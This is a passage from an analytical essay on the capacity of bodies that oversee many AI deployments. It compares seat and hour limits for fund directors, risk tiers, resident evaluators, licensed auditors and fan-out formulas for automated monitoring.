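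Reid and colleagues say that when the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the systems down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A hospital can pause a deployment the same day, but it may need months to hire someone who can test a model. Until then, the committee would have to stop accepting new deployments or approve them with less review than it had decided was safe.

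## Do limits on appointments or hours work?

A rule limiting how much an oversight body takes on could keep it from reaching that point. Financial regulators already have rules like this for company directors. Ireland's central bank introduced one for fund directors in 2015 and has reviewed their work several times since.

### Ireland's warning line

Many international fund managers set up their funds in Ireland, where each fund needs at least two directors who live there. The Central Bank of Ireland counted 2,057 active fund directors in its *Review of the Number of Directorships held by Individuals* (2015). Thirteen of them held 652 seats, or about 50 each. The Irish Times' *Irish directors on international boards may have to scale back* put the usual fee at about €20,000 per seat, so 50 seats would bring in about €1 million a year.

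The Central Bank of Ireland set a warning threshold for fund directors but didn't forbid anyone to hold 50 seats. *Fund Management Company Boards* (2015) explains that a director crosses the threshold by holding more than 20 directorships and also working more than 2,000 hours a year, or roughly 230 nine-hour days. The hours include all professional work, even outside the fund industry.

When a fund wants to appoint a director who is above the threshold, its board has to state in a letter how much time the director will give the fund. Some funds for professional investors also lose access to a 24-hour authorisation process. Existing funds with such directors move up the queue for reviews of how well their boards work. Gareth Murphy, then the bank's head of markets supervision, told reporters that the threshold was "not a target" but would put directors "on our radar screen".

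A director with 2,000 hours a year can give each of 20 boards 100 hours, or each of 50 boards 40 hours. A lawyer who spends 1,600 of those hours on a full-time job could give each of 50 boards only eight. The central bank also tells directors to keep some time free for unexpected problems. A director with 20 boards and no other job who keeps a fifth of the 2,000 hours free has 80 hours for each board.

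The line is flawed because a director has to exceed both numbers to cross it. Someone who gives 100 hours to each of 21 boards works 2,100 hours and crosses the line. Someone who gives 30 hours to each of 60 boards works 1,800 hours and doesn't, although that workload is more worrying. According to IFSC.ie (2015), Murphy suggested that the bank would check a director's hours first and count the seats only if the hours were too high, which would miss the same person. The bank says it also considers other factors, so it could still catch this director.

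### What changed in Ireland

In 2016 the central bank looked more closely at sub-funds, which are separate portfolios inside one legal fund. It read board papers and minutes and found that directors spent between 2 and 11 hours on each sub-fund, according to William Fry's *Directors' Time Commitments in Managing Sub-Funds* (2016). Dechert's *Investment Funds Update Europe* confirms that these are yearly figures. Sub-funds tended to need more time if they had complex strategies or a varied group of investors, or if the director dealt with many sponsors and service providers.

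This range makes the number of boards a poor guide to workload. A director on the boards of 20 funds, each with ten sub-funds, would need 400 hours a year for the sub-funds at 2 hours each, or 2,200 hours at 11 hours each.

The same year, the Central Bank of Ireland (2016) announced "significant progress" in reducing the concentration of seats after extensive talks with directors, but it gave no figures. Less concentration also doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. If the 13 busiest directors had each cut down to 20 seats, they would have given up 392 in total. The funds would have been no better supervised than before if the people who took over those seats also spent 40 hours on each.

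Fees make this outcome fairly likely. A director paid €20,000 by a fund earns €500 an hour for 40 hours of work, but only €200 an hour for 100 hours. Funds that want more of a director's time may have to pay for it, and a limit on seats doesn't require them to.

Five years after the Central Bank of Ireland set its warning threshold, many boards still had serious weaknesses. The bank's *CP86 Thematic Review High Level Findings* (2020) lists minutes with too little detail to show whether directors had challenged anyone, a lack of evidence that boards had approved sub-funds, and staffing below what the bank expected. Boards might have been worse without the threshold, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent these weaknesses.

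The most encouraging figures come from a survey reported in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Follow up on thematic review of fund management companies' governance* (2022). The average time directors committed had almost doubled since 2019, and the average company had the equivalent of 10 full-time people in management and support roles, up from 3.2.

Part of the increase may come from a change in which companies took part. The 2019 review covered 358 companies, while 148 completed the 2022 survey. Most of those that disappeared were self-managed investment companies. If their directors had worked relatively few hours, the loss of those companies would have raised the average even if nobody worked longer. The survey measured time and staff, not whether directors found more problems.

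Any real improvement may be due more to a different rule. In 2020 the central bank told companies that even the smallest should have at least three full-time staff, and it carried out the 2022 survey to see how they had responded. The bank suggests that the cost of this minimum could have contributed to self-managed companies' decisions to restructure. Much of their business went to larger firms that manage funds for others. Ireland reduced the concentration of board seats among directors, but more of the work later became concentrated in fewer companies.

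Guidance from November 2025 still refers firms to the warning line, according to Maples Group's *Updates to the Irish Fitness and Probity Regime*. The line may not last in its present form, because the central bank is reviewing its governance rules for fund management companies more broadly, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Central Bank of Ireland reviews delegation in the funds sector* (2026).

### Limits in other places

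Luxembourg uses similar numbers but avoids the flaw in the Irish test. Its financial regulator, the CSSF (2018), tells directors of fund management companies to hold no more than 20 positions and work no more than 1,920 hours a year. A director who exceeds either number, such as the director with 60 boards and 1,800 hours, has to explain in writing how they will find the time, including what technical and administrative support they will have.

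The CSSF may count related positions as one, such as seats at funds with the same founder, if the director can show that the work overlaps. Both limits must be lower for directors of complex businesses or those who work part-time. The CSSF updated the form for declaring positions in March 2026.

The European Union limits how many board seats directors of significant banks can hold. A 2018 government answer published by the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, gives the limit as four non-executive seats, or one executive seat and two non-executive ones. The rule therefore treats running a company as equal to sitting on two boards. Seats within one corporate group count as one, and the regulator can allow one extra non-executive seat.

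The same answer gives a limit of 25 seats in Ireland for directors of captive insurers, which companies set up to insure their own risks. So a director can hold about six times as many seats in one part of the financial industry as in another. A single cap for all AI oversight bodies would fail to account for differences at least as large.

The Cayman Islands changed its law after the scandal over directors with hundreds of board seats. *The Directors Registration and Licensing Law, 2014* requires a licence for anyone who is a director of 20 or more regulated funds or certain investment firms. The regulator has to be satisfied that the applicant has "sufficient capacity" for the work, but the law doesn't define this or set a maximum number of appointments.

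The law also exempts people who work for licensed company managers or fund administrators and requires them only to register. This exemption could cover many of the busiest directors, because most of them worked for directorship firms. Investors can look up whether a director is licensed or registered, but Mourant's *The Director Registration and Licensing Regime in the Cayman Islands* explains that the search doesn't show how many seats the director has.

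Shareholders can set limits too. ISS, which advises investors how to vote, opposes directors who sit on more than five public company boards, or more than three if they are also a public company's chief executive, according to Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart August 2026* (2026). In *Proposed Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026*, ISS said it was still considering the policy but would leave it unchanged for the year.

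| Rule | Limit | What happens above it | How related seats count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish funds | More than 20 seats and more than 2,000 hours | Closer scrutiny and slower authorisation | No fixed method |
| Luxembourg fund managers | 20 positions or 1,920 hours | Written justification | Sometimes as one |
| Significant EU banks | Four non-executive seats, or one executive and two non-executive | Not allowed, except for one extra seat with permission | As one within a group |
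| Irish captive insurers | 25 seats | Not allowed | Not stated |
| Cayman funds | 20 or more seats | Licence needed, with exemptions | Separately |
| ISS voting policy | More than five boards, or three for a chief executive | Advice to vote against the director | Listed subsidiaries count separately |

*2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (Mayberry, 2025) reports that fewer American directors have significant outside commitments, even though investors became more willing to support directors over the limit on outside board seats. Voting policies may have contributed to the decline, but so may companies' own rules or the growing demands of each seat.

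The merger studies found gains at ordinary companies when a director lost a seat elsewhere, which is some indirect evidence that caps could help. But those seats disappeared along with the acquired companies. Under a cap, another director has to take the seat, and the result depends on how much time and skill that person brings.

### Objections to limits

One objection to limiting the number of seats a person can hold is that it ignores how complex each seat is. Regulators have partly answered this by also counting hours, grouping similar positions and lowering the limit for difficult ones. Each adjustment makes the rule fairer but harder to check, because someone has to decide which positions are similar and which are difficult.

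A cap also removes experienced people from some boards. This is a serious drawback if busy directors learn things on one board that help them on another, as some do. The Central Bank of Ireland acknowledged this argument but replied that the country had more than 2,000 active directors and that funds would benefit from a wider range of people. The 13 busiest made up less than 1% of those directors. The bank's reply is weaker where few people are qualified. A hospital might have only one person who can test a language model, and a strict cap could leave some deployments with a reviewer who can't.

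Hours are easy to misreport, since directors usually declare their own. Under the Irish and Luxembourg rules, a busy director has a reason to report fewer hours than they work. A minimum number of hours per board would instead encourage directors to report too many. Asking for both the total and the hours for each board helps, because the figures have to agree. For example, a director with 50 boards who reports a total of 1,900 hours can report an average of only 38 hours per board.

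Regulators can check these figures against documents, as the central bank did in 2016. But minutes that barely record a discussion can't show how long anyone prepared for it.

### A draft rule for AI oversight bodies

A cap on the number of deployments would be hard to justify for AI because the earlier estimate ranged from 20 to 83 depending on one unknown figure. It would also be easy to evade. A hospital with 56 deployments could meet a cap of 28 by splitting its committee in two and dividing the staff equally between them, but each deployment would still get the same number of hours.

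A better rule would make the body declare its workload and explain how it will manage, much as Luxembourg does. Each year, the body would have to list:

- every deployment it supervises, with its risk class and base model;
- the hours it spent on each deployment last year and plans to spend next year, with shared tests of base models listed separately;
- its members and staff, their relevant skills, and the hours they have for reviews after their other work;
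- the hours it keeps free for incidents, and the largest number of deployments that run on one base model.

The imaginary hospital committee, with its 3,360 hours a year, might declare the following plan. The hours per deployment are illustrative.

| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests of base models | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| High-risk deployments | 12 | 80 | 960 |
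| Medium-risk deployments | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Low-risk deployments | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Reserve for incidents | – | – | 672 |
| Unassigned | – | – | 128 |

The committee has room for only one more high-risk deployment. Its reserve of hours also looks too small. If the 72 deployments are spread evenly over the four base models, a fault in one model would affect 18 of them. Investigating those at 40 hours each would take 720 hours, more than the whole reserve. The committee should therefore name in advance the deployments it would pause.

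The body would need to justify its plan if the planned hours exceeded those available, or if any high-risk deployment got less than a set minimum. Either condition alone should trigger this requirement, to avoid the flaw in the Irish test. Until the body had a credible plan, it could accept new deployments only to replace old ones.

The declaration has to go to someone who can enforce the limits. The Irish central bank can delay a fund's authorisation, but a hospital committee that reports only to itself is unlikely to delay a deployment. The hospital's governing board, or a regulator with the authority, could receive the figures instead. Publishing the number of deployments and the hours for each risk class would also give outsiders more information than the Cayman register does.

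Whoever receives the declaration should check some of it. Reviewers' notes and records of when they opened files would help show whether they had done the work. The risk classes need checking too, because in this example the committee could save 75 hours a year by reclassifying a deployment from high risk to low.

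## How else could oversight of many AI systems be organised?

A committee that reports its workload honestly may find it has promised more review than it can deliver. If it can't turn deployments away, it has to divide the work differently or find more people.

Suppose the imaginary hospital committee still has 3,360 hours a year, but the hospital now runs 200 deployments on four base models, with 50 on each. Twenty are high-risk, five on each model. The committee uses 800 hours to test the base models and keeps a fifth of its time, 672 hours, for incidents. That leaves 1,888 hours, or about nine per deployment if divided equally. The search formula, with its assumed constant of 50 hours, then gives a 17% chance of finding a serious fault in a deployment's own instructions, tools or data.

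### Risk tiers

The cheapest change requires no new staff. The committee rates the risk of each deployment, fully reviews the high-risk ones and reviews only a random sample of the rest. If it spends an hour on each rating and 20 hours on each of 18 deployments drawn from the 180 lower-risk ones, it has 1,328 hours left for the 20 high-risk deployments, or about 66 each. Its chance of finding a fault in one of them then rises to 73%.

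The other 180 deployments lose most of their review. If every deployment had one serious fault, the committee would find about 21 faults a year instead of 34, but 15 of them would be in high-risk deployments instead of three. On these numbers, tiers are worthwhile if a fault in a high-risk deployment does a little over twice as much harm as one elsewhere. The difference in harm between a missed brain bleed and a garbled meeting transcript is surely larger than that. The evidence on targeted inspections and on risky banks also supports concentrating the hours on high-risk deployments.

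All of this depends on the first rating being correct. A high-risk tool wrongly rated as low-risk has a one-in-ten chance of a 20-hour check each year, so the committee has about a 3% chance of finding its fault, compared with 73% if the rating had been right. If four such tools were among the 180, the yearly sample would have a 65% chance of including none of them. Departments also have a reason to seek a low rating, because it gets their tools approved sooner.

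Even a correct rating can go out of date. The Federal Reserve sorts banks into tiers by size. According to its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, but it moved to the programme for large banks only in 2021, and stricter requirements followed gradually. An AI tool's rating can similarly become outdated if a department starts using the tool's summaries of clinic notes to decide which patients to see first, even if the tool's instructions stay the same. The committee should therefore rate a tool again whenever its use changes, and someone outside the department should check the rating.

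### Several specialised bodies

The hospital could instead split the committee into four, each responsible for one base model and the 50 deployments that run on it. The total hours would stay the same, but less time would be left for oversight because each body needs its own meetings and has to keep in touch with the others. If that takes 60 hours a year per body, and each body also uses risk tiers, the time per high-risk deployment falls from 66 hours to 54.

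In exchange, reviewers get to know one model well. They would break even if this familiarity let them work about 22% faster. That seems plausible, since usability specialists who knew a type of interface found far more problems in it than other specialists did. The better returns of the fund families with cluster boards are weaker evidence, because they may have had other causes.

Dividing the work by sector, with one body for radiology and another for patient messages, would put the right clinicians on each case. But each sector probably uses all four base models, and if every body tested every model itself, the tests would take 3,200 of the 3,360 hours. The bodies would therefore need one shared test that they all trust.

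Separate bodies also tend to develop different standards. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so both see the same bank within a short time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare them and found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule decides who inspects a bank and when, the difference can't be due to federal examiners getting riskier banks. A hospital department that noticed such a gap between two AI oversight bodies could choose its base model so that the more lenient body supervised it.

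Some risks may also be no one's responsibility. Before the 2008 financial crisis, state regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, and a federal savings-bank regulator was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. None of them stopped another AIG unit from selling enormous amounts of protection on mortgage securities, which led to a government rescue. Two oversight bodies could similarly miss the risks of an AI tool that uses one model to describe a scan and another to write the letter. The hospital can reduce this risk by naming one lead body for each deployment.

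### A small board with a large staff

When a hospital's oversight board has part-time members, their time limits the board's work long before the hospital's budget does. Professional staff could do the testing and drafting, leaving only the decisions to the board. The directorship firms that served hundreds of hedge funds worked in much the same way.

If the hospital committee had six full-time staff, about as many as Duke Health's team, instead of two, it could spend 271 hours on each high-risk deployment. Each extra employee adds about 51 hours per high-risk deployment, after the usual deductions for administration and incidents. Eventually, the members' own time would limit how many deployments the committee could handle. If all five members spend two hours deciding on each high-risk deployment, 20 deployments take 200 of their 800 usable hours, so they could decide on at most 80 a year.

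The main cost is four more salaries every year, and the main weakness is that the board depends on its staff. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes a similar dependence at OpenAI at the time. One team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a safety advisory group, which decided whether to pass its concerns to the company's leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members in consultation with the board, and nothing protected them from dismissal. The board was supposed to be able to overrule the chief executive, but it got its information from people the chief executive controlled.

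Caputo suggests giving an AI company's safety staff protections like those of independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to ratify their appointments, the company could not easily remove them, and their budget would come from a separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth. This would slow some decisions and take money from other work. Nobody has tested whether it improves AI oversight, and protecting the staff won't help if the board is weak. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the directors soon left.

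A new board can easily end up with members but no staff. In September 2026 President Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If each member worked two hours a week, the board would have 1,000 hours a year for the whole country. The size of its staff would matter much more than who its members were.

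### Overseers inside the company

Overseers can also work full-time inside the organisation they oversee, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Two residents would bring the hospital's figure to 169 hours per high-risk deployment. Two more people in the committee's office would add the same number of hours, so the case for residents depends on their noticing things that nobody has written down.

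AI developers have begun to try this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In a passage quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. The next month Anthropic let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements, and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

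If all six stayed full-time for a year, they would spend about 10,800 hours on one company. The Fed spent an average of 6,900 hours a year on each bank with over $10 billion in assets, though the largest of these banks must have received far more.

The residents soon disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But the reviewers thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A resident team that had lost its independence would probably not have published that disagreement.

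However, outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

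Before the team moved in, SE Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor can restrict a bank's growth, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR can only report what it finds, so it doesn't count as an oversight body.

Loss of independence is a familiar problem in bank supervision. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the New York Fed's supervision in 2009, found that its staff were too deferential to the banks, partly because they relied on the banks for information. The usual remedy is to rotate staff. Resident nuclear inspectors, for example, must move after seven years at most. The drawback is that each new inspector needs time to learn what the previous one knew.

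Rotation would help less where all the qualified people know one another. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Reassigning an evaluator from one AI company to another would not remove these ties. Recruiting from banks, hospitals or accounting firms might bring in people without them, but those recruits would have to learn how to test a model.

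### Licensed private auditors

Government could also leave the inspections to private firms and supervise the firms. A regulator with 30 staff can't test every important AI model, but it might manage to watch five or six auditors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the most detailed version for developers of the most advanced models:

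1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have the technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies and agrees to meet its safety and security standards.
3. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. In return, people harmed when someone else misuses the developer's models can't sue the developer. This protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
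5. The commission audits the private bodies periodically and can revoke their licences.

Developers might all choose the most lenient auditor. Ball would discourage this by having every developer that uses an auditor lose its legal protection at once if the commission revokes that auditor's licence. A careful company would then avoid a lax auditor, because a disaster at another client could end its own protection. But the threat may be weakest against the largest auditors, where it matters most, because the commission might hesitate to strip, say, half the industry of protection. Ball calls the mechanism a "blunt instrument", meant only for serious misconduct.

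The plan is voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out and risk being sued. It also needs auditors who understand advanced AI, and many of them will have worked for AI companies and may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making auditors sell these shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of auditing organisations, and limiting the proportion of staff they make up.

Ball would have auditors oversee whole companies rather than models, because models change too often to be a stable unit of oversight. Each auditor's span would stay small, since few companies build the most advanced models. But the auditors would not read a hospital's discharge letters. In the hospital example, they could take over the base-model tests, freeing the 800 hours the committee spends on them and raising its time per high-risk deployment from 66 hours to 106. One good audit could save thousands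 of hospitals from repeating the same tests.

The auditor's mistakes would also affect all the hospitals that relied on it. In the example, the committee's own 200-hour test had a 98% chance of finding a serious fault in a base model. If the committee gives up that test and the auditor tests carelessly, a fault could reach 50 deployments. The hospital would need to see the auditor's methods and results, but redactions like those at Anthropic could prevent this.

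### Laws, bills and the White House accord

Laws passed so far demand much less than Ball's plan. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it covers their tools. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large AI developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

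The European Union's 2025 code of practice asks developers that sign it to get independent evaluations of their most capable models, unless they search and can't find a qualified evaluator. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, is closer to Ball's plan, because it would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also considering a single private standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. With only one overseer, developers couldn't choose a more lenient one, but nobody could compare its work with a competitor's.

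The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times.

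The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. They will therefore hire the auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

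Auditors have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from such rules, but the best experiment on private auditors suggests their concern is justified.

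### Who pays the auditor?

In Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also tested extra pollution inspections, many industrial plants must have a yearly environmental audit. A plant normally chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, spent two years testing an alternative on 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers:

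- assigned the auditor at random;
- paid a fixed fee from a common pool;
- sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was actually over the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered, not just the auditors' character.

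The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than an AI model's behaviour. Two competent auditors might test the same model differently and honestly disagree. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes it even harder to tell a dishonest audit from an outdated one.

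Even so, the six companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did under the system that failed. They could instead pay into a common pool and let someone else assign the auditors. Ball's plan would be harder to adapt, because it relies on developers choosing among competing auditors. Random assignment would stop developers from picking lenient auditors, but it would also remove most of the reward auditors get for doing good work. As a compromise, developers could choose their auditors and the government could repeat a random sample of the tests.

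### When there are too few auditors

Strict licensing can make auditors more trustworthy but also too scarce. In the European Union, riskier medical devices need approval from a private certifier, known as a notified body. The CT tool would need this approval. A tougher law took effect in 2021, requiring certifiers to qualify again.

Only 36 had done so by January 2023, the European Commission reported when it proposed giving manufacturers more time. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to avoid losing devices that hospitals relied on. Many devices therefore stayed on sale under the weaker rules that the new law was meant to replace.

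An AI licensing law could create the same queue, since very few people can test an advanced model well. A government could license auditors before it makes audits compulsory, then require audits first from the companies whose models matter most. It should also decide in advance whether a model can launch if its audit is late. Allowing the launch makes the rule ineffective when auditors are scarce, but blocking it will lead every developer to press the government to license more auditors, including bad ones.

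### Hours per high-risk deployment

The table compares the structures for the hospital's 20 high-risk deployments. Every structure except equal shares includes risk tiers. The hours cover only each deployment's own instructions, tools and data. The search formula's constant is 50 hours for an ordinary fault and 225 hours for a hard one, as in the earlier example with faults of mixed difficulty.

| Structure | Full-time staff | Hours per high-risk deployment | Chance of finding an ordinary fault | Chance of finding a hard fault |
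|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 9 | 17% | 4% |
| Risk tiers | 2 | 66 | 73% | 26% |
| Four specialised bodies, no faster than before | 2 | 54 | 66% | 21% |
| Licensed auditors test the base models | 2 | 106 | 88% | 38% |
| Two resident overseers | 4 | 169 | 97% | 53% |
| Small board with a larger staff | 6 | 271 | Over 99% | 70% |

Risk tiers offer the best value for money, so a hospital should probably start with them. After the first two hires, adding people does little to help find ordinary faults, but it keeps improving the chance of finding hard ones. The figure for licensed auditors assumes that their tests are at least as good as the ones the committee gave up. The formula also leaves out the main benefit of residents or specialists, who may notice faults that a stranger would miss however long they looked.

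The structures also differ in how they handle a surge of incidents. If one base model develops a fault, investigating all 50 of its deployments at 40 hours each would take 2,000 hours. With risk tiers, the committee could investigate the five high-risk deployments in 200 hours and pause the other 45. If it used only the time reserved for incidents, those 200 hours would take about 15 weeks with two staff, nine with two residents added, and six with a staff of six. The committee could finish sooner by postponing routine reviews, as the Fed did with its small banks, but that would shift the risk to the deployments whose reviews were postponed.

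## How far can automated monitoring extend a body's reach?

A hospital that can't afford four more salaries may hope to supervise as many deployments by using software instead. The imaginary committee with 200 deployments could spend about nine hours a year on each, while a program can check every discharge letter as soon as the assistant drafts it. Software can also monitor deployments between reviews. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to oversee AI agents and step in when necessary.

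### What software can take over

For the discharge-letter assistant, software can save every letter with the model version that produced it. It can also compare this month's letters with last month's to detect drift, flag letters that leave out a drug on the patient's chart, and summarize the results on one page for the committee. The members still have to decide how many missing drugs are too many and judge unclear cases, such as a letter that omits a drug because the doctor meant to stop it. They also have to order the hospital to change or pause the assistant.

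Screening works best where a program can check the answer. Reid and colleagues note that AI agents do well at writing software partly because programs can verify the results, and struggle in fields like law, where a qualified person has to judge the work. Similarly, a monitoring program can compare a letter with a list of drugs, but it will have more trouble telling whether a reassuring message should have told the patient to go to hospital.

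The law may also require people to stay involved. Gaube and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study people supervising several robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention (its neglect time) and how long a person then needs to get it back on track (the interaction time). Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), give this formula:

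fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten. If the discharge-letter assistant works acceptably for 156 working hours, about a month, and then needs four hours of review, one full-time reviewer could handle 160 ÷ 4 = 40 such deployments. Software that cut the review to two hours would raise the number to 79, and so would an assistant that ran for 312 hours before needing the four-hour review.

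These are best cases. Olsen and Goodrich expect interactions to take more effort as one person takes on more robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. They also warn that a robot can seem to be making good progress towards its target while heading into a dead end. Misleading signs of progress are probably the bigger problem for AI deployments. Neglect time ends when the letters become unacceptable, whether or not anybody notices, so a hospital that never checks its letters may believe the assistant can run unattended for years.

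Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't realised that anything is wrong. If the assistant produces bad letters for eight working hours before the reviewer gets to it, the fan-out falls from 40 to 14.

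Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and lost awareness caused 264 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people tried each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

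The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the software carried out planned actions unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up. A committee overseeing AI could likewise lose track of the deployments while working through a dashboard full of recommendations.

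*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested a further correction, which separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It reports that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out, and that the real number falls further below the maximum as the operator's estimate gets worse. A reviewer who misjudges how long a deployment can run alone will either waste time checking it too early or check it too late.

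Some robots now need very little help on average. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practising a task with test tubes needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes. The researchers estimate that ten of these robots would take 31% of one operator's time, but they caution that an average doesn't show how often several robots will need help at once.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have some of the highest published ratios of machines to people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. By June the fleet had grown to 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). That would be 50 cars per agent if the number of agents stayed the same.

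These ratios don't measure fan-out, because some of the cars are parked and some of the agents may be idle. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week, so it had less than two minutes of agent time per ride. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time the cars needed. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

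Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's agents as "overseeing" the cars, but Waymo says they don't continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the driving system, which can reject their advice. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI system reaches its limits from detecting errors in its work. The agents' job is closer to taking over, since a car that misreads the road without detecting any uncertainty won't request help.

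Waymo's description doesn't suggest that an agent who noticed the same mistake in many cars could order a software change. Agents can also introduce mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Agents who only answer cars' questions aren't supervising them, just as a hospital committee that only answered departments' questions wouldn't be supervising their tools. One agent per 43 cars is therefore a poor precedent for an oversight body.

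Remote assistants' workloads also surge. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, an assistant at the robotaxi company Pony.ai spent several hours checking on stopped cars and calling their passengers, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Caixin Global's *Chinese robotaxi firms race to cut costs* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on March 31, 2026.

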